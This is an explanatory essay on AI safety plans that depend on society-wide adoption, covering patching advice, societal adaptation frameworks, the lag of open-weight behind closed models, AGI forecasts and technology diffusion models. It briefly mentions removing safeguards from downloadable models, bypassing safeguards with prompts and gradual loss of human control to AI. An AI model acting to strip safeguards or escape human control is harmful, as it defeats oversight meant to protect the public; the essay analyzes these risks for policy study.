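# Judging AI safety plans that need society-wide behavior change

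## Which AI safety plans depend on a whole society changing its behavior?

AI safety plans are proposals for preventing advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction, or loss of human control. Most of the well-known plans concern how the few companies that build the most capable systems test a model, who they let use it, and whether they train it at all. Other plans depend on nearly everyone else changing their behavior before AI passes some level of capability.

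British officials are already urging a plan that needs nearly everyone to take part. SQ Magazine reported that on May 1, 2026, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published a warning about a coming "patch wave". He said organizations should expect a rush of updates (patches) because AI models had become good at finding security flaws and decades of neglected code contained many of them. Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’* quotes him advising "all organisations, irrespective of size" to prepare. He recommended starting with systems that face the public internet and working inward, turning on automatic updates wherever a supplier offers them, and replacing old equipment that no longer receives fixes.

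The hope is that most software will be fixed before AI hacking tools are widely available. When an AI model finds a flaw, the software's maker has to confirm it and publish a fix, and each organization that runs the software has to learn of the fix and install it before an attacker with a good enough tool exploits the flaw. AI companies and software makers handle the early steps, and relatively few companies make the most widely used products. But in Britain alone, millions of organizations, including hospitals, haulage firms, parish charities and dental practices, each decide separately whether to install the fixes.

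The British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, which predates Whitehouse's warning, found that 34 percent of businesses and 20 percent of charities had a policy of applying security updates within 14 days. These figures probably understate how many stay current, because a firm with no policy may still get updates automatically. When prompted, 58 percent of businesses recalled some government guidance on cyber security. Of those, 38 percent had changed something as a result and 46 percent had done nothing. So about 22 percent of all businesses both recalled guidance and acted on it, though acting could mean a single staff training session. In about 3 percent of the smallest firms, the person in charge of cyber security held an IT job.

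People who evaluate social programs call a chain like this a theory of change, meaning the stated steps by which an action should lead to its goal. Adoption is one person's or organization's decision to take up a tool or practice, and diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population. A broad-adoption plan is a safety plan that works only if a large part of society adopts a tool, habit or norm. The NCSC's advice is a broad-adoption plan, at least in its last step.

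A developer-focused plan works by changing the behavior of a few AI companies, or of their suppliers and regulators. For example, when Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, it gave only about 50 partners access so that they could repair important software first. It announced about 150 more partners in June 2026 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), so the plan still involved a few hundred decisions at most. But restricting access also helps the NCSC's plan, because it lengthens the adaptation buffer, the period between a capability's first appearance in leading systems and its wide availability.

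### Four families of broad-adoption plan

Patching belongs to the largest group of these plans, those meant to harden society against misuse. Their proponents assume that somebody will eventually get a dangerous capability, so they try to reduce the damage that person can do with it.

Another family of plans would use AI to help people think and cooperate better. The research organization Forethought has argued for building such tools early, so that they are ready when the hard decisions about AI arrive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research guided by more than 100 experts, mentions similar work. According to the report, AI could make government more transparent, make it cheaper to monitor whether parties keep an agreement, and let citizens feed their views into decisions continuously, but a government able to analyze that much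 data could also use it for surveillance. How widely people would need to use these tools depends a lot on the tool. One that helps voters weigh claims would need many voters to use it, while one that helps diplomats verify a treaty might need a few hundred users.

Other plans try to establish a public norm against building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organized a Statement on Superintelligence that calls for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its release on October 22, 2025, with signatories as different as the AI pioneer Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The institute's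 website has since listed 134,015 signatures.

This plan depends on the public to bring about a legal ban and keep it in place, though it could also be classed as developer-focused, since the ban would bind only the few companies capable of breaking it. A norm is a rule of behavior that people follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. If the norm held, engineers would turn down the work and investors would refuse to fund it without waiting for a court, and a government that lifted the ban early would lose votes. Signatures show some of that disapproval, but they are weak evidence that the signers would act on it.

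The last family of plans relies on mass refusal. In early 2026, a campaign named QuitGPT urged people to abandon ChatGPT after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon. Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, reported the organizers' claim that 1.5 million people had taken action. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* later reported a claim of 2.5 million, against more than 900 million weekly users. Even the higher figure is under 0.3 percent of users, and it includes people who only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared a post about the boycott. The campaign was also a protest against the Pentagon deal, not superintelligence. Still, a boycott appeals largely because it needs neither a law nor the company's cooperation.

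### Societal adaptation

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give the fullest statement of the hardening approach in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and who has them. They compare this to climate policy, where cutting emissions and building flood defenses are separate jobs.

Their framework follows a harm from its origin. Somebody develops a capability; it becomes available to users (they call this step "diffusion", a different sense from the one above); somebody uses it in a dangerous way; an initial harm follows; and the harm has wider effects. Their running example is a criminal who uses a language model to write convincing personalized emails to the staff of a company, in order to get at its confidential files. If the company makes weapons and the criminal sells the files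 to a foreign state, people may eventually die. Measures at the first two steps change the AI or access to it. Adaptation covers the three later steps, with one type of intervention for each:

- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly. The company can keep its staff's names and contact details away from criminals, and the state can make punishment credible.
- Defense lowers the chance that the attempt succeeds. Staff learn to spot suspect emails, software flags them, and very few people can open the sensitive files without a colleague's approval.
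- Remedy limits the consequences once the attempt has succeeded. The company might, for instance, keep some false documents on its servers, so that a buyer cannot trust what the thief is selling.

Bernardi and colleagues work through three larger threats in the same way. One is AI-made election propaganda, for which they list proof-of-humanity checks on social media, public awareness campaigns and, in extreme cases, rerunning the vote. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun votes. Another is attacks on infrastructure, for which they list better intrusion detection, AI that finds and patches flaws, and backup power for hospitals.

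The third threat is a gradual loss of control as institutions hand more and more decisions to AI. The list of defenses is thinner here. It includes human sign-off on high-stakes decisions and agencies with the power to remove harmful AI decision-makers, which works only if the agencies are still in charge. It also includes heavy investment in making AI systems act as people wish even where people cannot supervise them. That is the technical alignment problem, which public preparation cannot solve. Bernardi and colleagues present the list as a brainstorming aid and do not claim that the particular measures would work.

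Some items on the list don't need mass adoption. For example, a court can order a new election. But awareness campaigns have no effect until many people hear them and change their behavior.

To choose and carry out these measures, a society has to repeat a cycle of three steps. It identifies, forecasts and assesses the risks; it identifies and evaluates possible responses; and it implements the good ones and measures whether they worked. "Resilience" here means the capacity to keep repeating this cycle. Most of the difficulty is in the third step, because governments, firms and often the general public need a shared understanding of what to do, institutions need the money and skill to do it, and some problems need several countries to act together. Bernardi and colleagues note that measures against smoking took decades after its harms were widely understood. They also worry that AI could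 create problems faster than society can respond, and that some of the damage could be permanent. Their framework doesn't include an estimate of how long one cycle takes, which would be the most useful number for a plan with a deadline (the uncertain date at which AI reaches the capability in question).

Bernardi and colleagues argue that society will have to adapt to dangerous AI capabilities because a few companies won't be able to keep them out of circulation. The cost of training a model to a given level of performance keeps falling. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took at least $4.6 million in computing by one estimate, and two years later Mosaic was offering the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A regulator that restricts models above a fixed level of capability therefore has to monitor more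 and smaller developers every year, and someday perhaps private individuals, which would be impractical and unpleasant. Safeguards are also unreliable. Some developers release models without them, small teams can cheaply remove them from any model whose trained parameters they can download, and Meta's Llama model was on the open internet a week after Meta began sharing it with researchers. Blocking a capability also blocks its good uses. For example, a model that refuses to discuss virology is less helpful to medical students.

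This is a good argument about any fixed level of capability, but a weaker one about the most advanced systems at a given moment, which may stay in a few hands however many people can reproduce last year's. GPT-3 no longer worries people, so counting the organizations that have passed its level helps us measure how quickly a fixed level becomes widely attainable, but reveals little about how many developers could build something dangerous and new. Bernardi and colleagues concede much of this. They say that controls tied to relative performance may remain feasible, and they present adaptation as a complement. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), on models with downloadable parameters, likewise says that preparing society must "reinforce, not replace" governing AI at its source.

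Bengio and colleagues found little concrete research on how well the measures work against AI risks, and many of the measures were at an early stage or had not been systematically evaluated. They sort the measures by whether each helps a society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards, but their examples, which include two-factor authentication and vaccine stockpiles, come from dangers unrelated to AI. They were writing in February 2026, before AI discovered a large number of software flaws that spring and one of the measures was tested in practice.

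Resilience is also short of money, because its benefits are spread so widely that no single company or agency gains enough to pay for it. Most broad-adoption plans have this problem. Bengio and colleagues cite grants from the UK's AI Security Institute totaling up to £4 million and a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI, compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024 alone. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to causes that include resilience, without setting aside a specific amount for it.

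Even measuring a country's starting point is difficult. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) proposed scoring countries on indicators such as how quickly they adopt patches, and tried the method on Australia. They could identify gaps, but had trouble saying whether Australia was ready because there was no agreed standard of adequate resilience and they had no scores from other countries for comparison.

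### Between a few companies and everyone

The two kinds of plan shade into each other, and software updates show how. In April 2026 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, released a version with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* was jubilant: "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed, provided that defenders can write the patches and get them to users quickly. One company had done all the repair work, and it protected only the people who installed the new version. (A reader commented under Schneier's post that the news was a reminder to update Firefox on Android.)

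How much users' diligence matters depends on the software maker's earlier choices. Zcash, a cryptocurrency, sets old versions of its software to expire, so users must upgrade to stay on the network. Automatic updates have nearly the same effect. *Who Patches the Lightning Network?* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that automatic updates are the main influence on how fast users patch, and that a vendor's speed in issuing fixes matters more than users' promptness in installing them.

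By contrast, a fix can spread slowly when each owner has to install it. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked internet-exposed servers running Ollama, a program for operating AI models on one's own hardware, across five security fixes. Depending on the fix, 0.43 to 2.90 percent of the servers running an older version at the start had upgraded in place by the end. Another 30 to 65 percent could no longer be found, though some of their owners may have upgraded at a new address or moved behind a firewall. For each fix, at least 882 new servers also appeared that were already out of date.

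A plan's place on the range depends on how many separate decisions it needs, which can be far fewer than the number of people it protects. Other proposals fall in the middle. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) focuses on the companies that deploy AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf), whose design choices can help others respond when an agent fails. These companies far outnumber leading AI developers but are far fewer than users. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests guarding the physical supply chain where someone might combine an AI model with sensitive biological data. That would require persuading suppliers of biological materials but not the general public.

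Plans that need broad adoption also have to work before a deadline. The writer Anil Dash (2026) compared the patching emergency to the Y2K bug, when organizations everywhere had to repair software that stored years as two digits, except that now "we don't know what date the new millennium starts". Anyone judging such a plan still has to estimate that date. They also have to ask how fast people have adopted comparable tools and norms in the past, how many people have to change this time, and whether a few companies could do the same job sooner. The hardest estimate is the chance that every step finishes before the deadline.

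## How much time do such plans have?

How much time a plan has depends on the danger. Criminals can't use an AI capability until they can get a model that has it, usually some months after a leading company builds the first one. If the danger is a superhuman system that its own developer can't control, there may be no such delay, and the plan has only until somebody builds it.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

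AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes two kinds of target for AI policy in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A frontier target concerns the most advanced systems at any moment, whatever they can do. A fixed-capability target concerns one level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid or make smallpox in a garage.

Training the world's best model takes more computing power every year, so a regulator who cares only about the frontier has few companies to watch. But once a model has reached a given level, matching it quickly gets cheaper, as Bernardi and colleagues showed with GPT-3. Toner says that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the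 gap at a year or less in August 2025.

Using a capability gets cheaper too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later, on hacking tasks that both solved every time. At list prices, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

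Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed keeping dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, locking down models' trained parameters and building in safeguards. In response, Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants but would eventually have to scrutinize anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks some of the proposed measures are promising for frontier targets. Export controls can limit who builds a cluster of several hundred thousand chips, even though they can't stop someone from stacking eight in a basement.

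To deal with misuse, Toner instead proposes making full use of the adaptation buffer, the period when people know roughly what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare. Her examples, which she offers as a sketch and not as expert advice, include helping infrastructure operators rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen a buffer. Governments and companies can delay wide availability somewhat, for instance by keeping new leading models private for a while, as most companies already do. They can also get better at forecasting specific capabilities, so that preparation starts before any model has them. When OpenAI reported that its Deep Research tool was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, she concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

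Toner doesn't promise that this will work. If AI advances so fast that several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, "I don't particularly like our chances," she writes. Even a single threat could arrive too soon if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking, or if infrastructure operators prove very hard to change.

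She also leaves loss of control out of the argument. People have long experience of adapting to the misuse of powerful tools, but no experience of living with machines smarter than themselves. A buffer also helps only if the leading systems are safe while their developers alone have them, because a system that is itself dangerous could start causing harm in the developer's own data center.

### How long is the buffer?

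Researchers usually estimate the buffer by measuring how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it, and nobody can recall it after its release.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by about three months on average. Its May 2026 estimate was four months. Both estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. For the second estimate, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It then counted the days since that date and averaged the counts over the whole period.

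The estimated lag depends a lot on how "significantly" is defined. To allow for noise, Epoch repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark scores and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the model beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of these samples, which is a generous threshold. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

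A rough check also supports the longer figure. The average gap in May was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap is about seven months of progress.

The increase from three months to four probably doesn't mean much. The October estimate was really 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.3, and it averaged over almost three years using a slightly different method. The lag varied a lot in that time. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model for a while in 2024.

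A separate 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found a longer lag between closed and open-weight models of 8 to 10 months on the eight benchmarks with private questions, and a lag of 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones. Its method was simpler than Epoch's. It divided each benchmark's scores into steps, usually of five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model passing a step and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several steps in September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

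The most likely reason for the difference is that developers can see public questions. The questions may leak into the training data, or a developer may keep adjusting a model until its public scores rise. Makers of open-weight models seem to do more of this. Epoch says its own figure may be too low for the same reason.

The estimate from private benchmarks may be too long. To keep the questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through third-party hosting companies, and a faulty setup can lower those models' scores. OpenAI also had access to one of the supposedly private benchmarks, which may have raised closed models' scores. Even so, 8 to 10 months is probably more accurate for general ability, since real work doesn't resemble published test questions. A cautious defender would still plan around the shorter estimate from public benchmarks.

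Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones are closer together for hacking, where defenders most need them. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports an estimate of 5.7 months from Lyptus Research. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, reports that lag for the newer GLM-5.3. These groups used different tests, so it's hard to say whether the lag is shrinking.

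AISI warned in July that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview had brought in April. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself by September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the maker of GLM-5.3, but a US government testing center also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

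All these figures give the age of closed models that open-weight models have already matched. Today's best closed model could keep its lead for a longer or shorter time. The real buffer is shorter than the lag if a thief copies a closed model or a user gets past its safeguards with prompts, and longer if a company tells defenders about a capability before releasing the model.

### Forecasts of superhuman AI

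A plan to prepare for superhuman AI, or to establish a norm against building it, has to rely on forecasts of when that AI will arrive. In 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting it early, gave a 25 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) by the end of 2027 and a 50 percent chance by the end of 2029. He gave a 50 percent chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030. On his numbers, a plan that finishes at the end of 2027 has a 75 percent chance of being ready before AGI, and one that finishes two years later has a 50 percent chance. Quoting "2029" as his prediction would leave out this spread, including the half of his probability for AGI that falls after that year.

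Kokotajlo also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July they put the pace at about 75 percent, and by the same arithmetic the transition would run from roughly August 2027 to December 2028. These dates come from stretching a single scenario to fit the data, and they have no probabilities attached. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect slower growth in computing power and staff to delay the transition, and AI that automates AI research to bring it forward.

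Recent experience gives little reason to discount such early dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that readers could have done well by taking a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months.

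Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September.

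Most of the forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's own forecast for AI companies' revenue may turn out too high. The missed forecasts also largely share a cause, since nobody knew in early 2025 whether the previous year's faster progress would last, and it did. So these 18 months of surprises are weaker evidence than the number of missed forecasts suggests. They are a reason to move some probability toward earlier dates, but not to be confident of any particular year.

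Progress may now be speeding up further. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

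If a capability was four years away at the old rate of progress, doubling the rate would bring it to two. But METR's estimate of the speedup falls to 1.4 times when it includes other developers' models, which would leave almost three years. The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear right answers, and outsiders can't check much of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

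People may not agree on when a deadline has passed. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If they had, a plan that depends on the public noticing such a moment would have started late.

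Faster progress could shorten or lengthen the buffer. If progress doubles in speed and open-weight developers keep pace, staying 8 points behind, they will cover those 8 points in half the time. If the speed-up depends on powerful models that only the leading companies have, other developers may fall further behind.

### Is it worth buying a few months?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who argue that AI will affect the economy slowly, think these short lags undermine the case for restricting access to AI. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say that the gap between the leading models and publicly available ones is "at most a few months, not years". Nuclear nonproliferation has worked to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. They argue that to keep access restricted, a government would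 have to extend its control from the release of open-weight models to paid access to closed ones, and eventually perhaps to what researchers may publish. These controls would all depend on a single barrier, which a cheaper way to train models could break.

So they would put the effort into resilience. Their main precedent is software security. Early internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and teenagers brought down major websites. Companies responded with better browsers, payments for people who reported flaws, automated testing and faster patching, while computers stayed freely available. For years, anyone could use free tools that found flaws far faster than any human, and defenders benefited more than attackers.

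The release of GLM-5.3 supports Kapoor and Narayanan's main factual point, since another developer reached abilities similar to Mythos Preview's in about five months even though Anthropic had restricted access to it. But such a short buffer also leaves little time to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI's economic effects will be slow because organizations have to change how they work, and that attackers don't face this delay. The hospitals and power companies that need defending do face it.

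Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that governments have been bad at building resilience. It takes legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. They are close to Toner in accepting that modest restrictions could give defenders useful time. The disagreement is about how much liberty a government should sacrifice for a few more months, which depends on what defenders would do with the time. Three extra months could protect many organizations if they only have to install an existing fix, but would make little difference to a plan to retrain a country's workforce.

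### Plans that need one, five or fifteen years

If people wait for the capability to appear before starting a one-year plan against misuse, they would finish two to eight months late, because the buffer is only four to ten months. They would have some slack if they started on a good forecast, perhaps a year before the first model has the capability, or if they protected the most exposed organizations in the first few months. A one-year plan against superhuman AI has decent odds of finishing in time if it starts now, even on Kokotajlo's early dates.

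A five-year plan against misuse has to begin more than four years before the first model has the dangerous capability, when planners probably can't describe that capability in any detail. The plan therefore has to consist of measures that help against many threats, such as automatic software updates or better detection of disease outbreaks. For the same reason, Toner's list includes antiviral drugs that work on many viruses. A five-year plan against superintelligence that starts now would finish at the end of 2031, a year after the date by which Kokotajlo gives even odds that superintelligence will exist. Someone with later forecasts would be more hopeful, but would have to explain why the recent forecasting errors won't continue.

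A fifteen-year plan would finish in late 2041. Late protection against misuse is still worth something. A dangerous capability that spreads in 2028 will still be available in 2041, so a society that finishes its defenses then will be safer afterward, despite 13 years of exposure. The same can't be assumed for loss of control, where some of the harm might be permanent. A fifteen-year plan against loss of control can finish in time only if superhuman AI arrives much later than Kokotajlo expects or somebody slows its development.

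## How fast do new technologies spread, and does AI shorten the wait?

A plan may need one year or fifteen, depending mostly on how quickly people adopt what it asks them to use. Marketing researchers have measured adoption of household products since the 1960s, and economists have measured it for whole countries. This research was not about AI safety, and a protective tool that few people want will probably spread more slowly than a popular appliance.

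### The S-curve

Plotted over time, the share of people who have adopted a successful product usually forms a stretched S. Few people adopt it at first, then many do within a few years, and then growth slows because hardly anyone is left to adopt it. The sociologist Everett Rogers described this pattern in a 1962 book, and in 1969 the marketing professor Frank Bass turned it into an equation. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the many models that have grown out of it.

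Bass assumed that people adopt for two reasons. Some decide independently, perhaps after seeing an advertisement, and others copy people who already have the product. Let F be the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far. Those who haven't yet adopted do so at a yearly rate of p + qF, where p measures independent adoption and q measures imitation. At launch F is zero, so only p matters. As F grows, there are more people to copy, and imitation takes over. Solving the equation gives the share of adopters after t years:

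F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

By 2006 researchers had published more than 700 estimates or applications of the model. Hauser, Tellis and Griffin (2006) report that p averages about 0.03 and is fairly stable, while q averages about 0.4 and varies a lot between products. With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, a commonly quoted average, people who lack the product initially adopt it at a rate of 3 percent a year. Once half of the eventual adopters have it, the rate among the rest is 0.03 + 0.19, or 22 percent a year. The product reaches 25 percent of its eventual adopters after about 4.2 years, 50 percent after 6.5 and 90 percent after 11.8.

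The adaptation buffer, by comparison, lasts roughly four to ten months. If a defensive tool launched on the day a dangerous capability first appeared and spread at the typical rate, it would reach about 1 percent of its eventual users after four months and 3 percent after ten.

Changing p and q shows what a campaign would have to achieve:

| | Years to 25% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
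| Typical product (p = 0.03, q = 0.38) | 4.2 | 6.5 | 11.8 |
| Twice the independent adoption (p = 0.06) | 2.8 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| Twice the imitation (q = 0.76) | 2.9 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Ten times the independent adoption (p = 0.30) | 0.8 | 1.7 | 4.5 |

Doubling either p (the rate of independent adoption) or the rate of imitation helps about equally with the first quarter of adopters, but doubling imitation does much more to bring in the last ones. Somebody with only two years can't wait for imitation, and even ten times the usual rate of independent adoption takes four and a half years to reach 90 percent. They would need something like a legal requirement or a default setting, which raises p enormously because it doesn't depend on people copying each other.

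These figures are optimistic. F counts only eventual adopters, so if 40 percent of a population will ever adopt the tool, 90 percent of adopters is 36 percent of the population. The model also assumes that people start influencing each other on the first day. Muller and Peres, in *Innovation Diffusion*, point out that word of mouth usually takes time to start, so real curves often stay flat for longer at the beginning than the model predicts. Hauser and colleagues report that sales of a new household durable take off after six years on average, then grow for about eight more. Electronic products take off much sooner.

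The model is also better at describing the past than at forecasting. Estimates of p and q based on six years of sales can differ greatly from estimates based on eight, and a forecaster needs to have seen both the takeoff and the slowdown to estimate them reliably, by which time there isn't much left to forecast. Imitation may not even cause the S shape, because a falling price can produce the same curve as poorer buyers become able to afford the product. The cause matters for planning a safety campaign, since recruiting visible early users would make sense if imitation drives adoption, and a subsidy would make sense if price does.

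Diffusion seems to have become faster. Muller and Peres describe evidence that successive generations of a technology take off sooner but grow at similar rates once they do. A 2009 study of 12 product categories attributed the earlier takeoff to the passing of time rather than the change of generation. If that holds for safety tools, they would spread sooner mainly because the slow period before takeoff would be shorter.

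### How long earlier technologies took

Countries have been much slower to adopt new technologies than buyers of household goods. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. *How do new technologies diffuse* covers 31 technologies in 139 countries, including newer digital and energy technologies, and finds an average lag of 41 years.

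The average adoption lag is too pessimistic for software, because it includes railways and steel furnaces, which a country has to build, and because Comin and Hobijn found that newer technologies arrived faster than old ones. But the lag measures roughly how long a country takes to start using a technology, and a plan that depends on broad adoption needs much more use than that. According to *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), the gap in adoption lags between rich and poor countries has narrowed over 200 years, while the gap in how intensively they use each technology has widened. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that the spread of technologies doesn't follow the logistic curve, a simple S-curve, when the measure includes how much people use them. So a plan that tracks adoption by counting downloads could look nearly finished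 on the S-curve even if most people hardly use the tool.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) offers the best comparison of AI with earlier technologies. It counts from the first usable product of each technology: the power line from Niagara Falls for electricity (1896), mass-market machines for personal computers (1977), the commercial opening of the internet (1995), and OpenAI's release of GPT-2 for generative AI (February 2019).

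By that measure, 25 percent of employed Americans used a computer at work after seven years, and 46 percent did after 16. The internet reached 42 percent after about six years. Generative AI reached 45 percent in the second quarter of 2026, seven years after GPT-2. It has spread about as fast as the internet did and much faster than the PC.

Counting from GPT-2 makes AI adoption look slower than it felt, because hardly anyone used GPT-2 at work. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, generative AI took about three and a half years to reach 45 percent adoption. Esposito and Zhang treat the release of the IBM PC in 1981 as the equivalent moment for computers, and three years later only 25 percent of workers used one. AI spread faster than the PC from either starting point, though the size of the gap depends on which one is used.

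Firms have adopted AI more slowly than their employees, as they did with electricity and PCs. Esposito and Zhang report that 24 percent of US businesses with employees used AI for any purpose in October 2026, up from 17 percent in November 2025, when the Census Bureau first asked the question that way. On an older, narrower question about using AI to produce goods or services, the share was 3.7 percent in September 2023 and 10 percent two years later. An employee can open a chatbot without asking anyone, while a company may have to reorganize its records first. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that complex uses of AI depend on giving the model the right information, and suggested that the cost of modernizing company data may hold some firms back.

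Changing how people work takes the longest. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a survey in which 40 percent of US adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. By that measure, they argue, AI may have spread more slowly than the PC did, even though PCs were expensive.

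Their historical example is the electric motor. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. Factory owners gained little from installing motors in existing buildings. The gains came when they rebuilt factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. They could learn how only by trying it in one industry after another.

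Safety tools can fail at the same stage. If a company buys software that detects faked voices but never connects it to the phones its staff use to approve payments, it has adopted the tool but is no safer.

### Why HTTPS spread faster than IPv6

How fast a technology spreads depends heavily on what adopters get in return, as two upgrades to the internet show. HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website, so that someone on the same network can't read or alter it. Netscape introduced it in 1994, but twenty years later most page loads were still unencrypted. Site owners had to buy, install, and renew a certificate (a file that lets the browser check it has reached the right site), while visitors got most of the benefit.

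In December 2015 the nonprofit service Let's Encrypt opened to the public, offering free certificates that software could install and renew automatically. In January 2017 Google's Chrome browser began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to every unencrypted page. The encrypted share of pages loaded in Firefox rose from about 40 percent in late 2015 to about 80 percent in early 2020.

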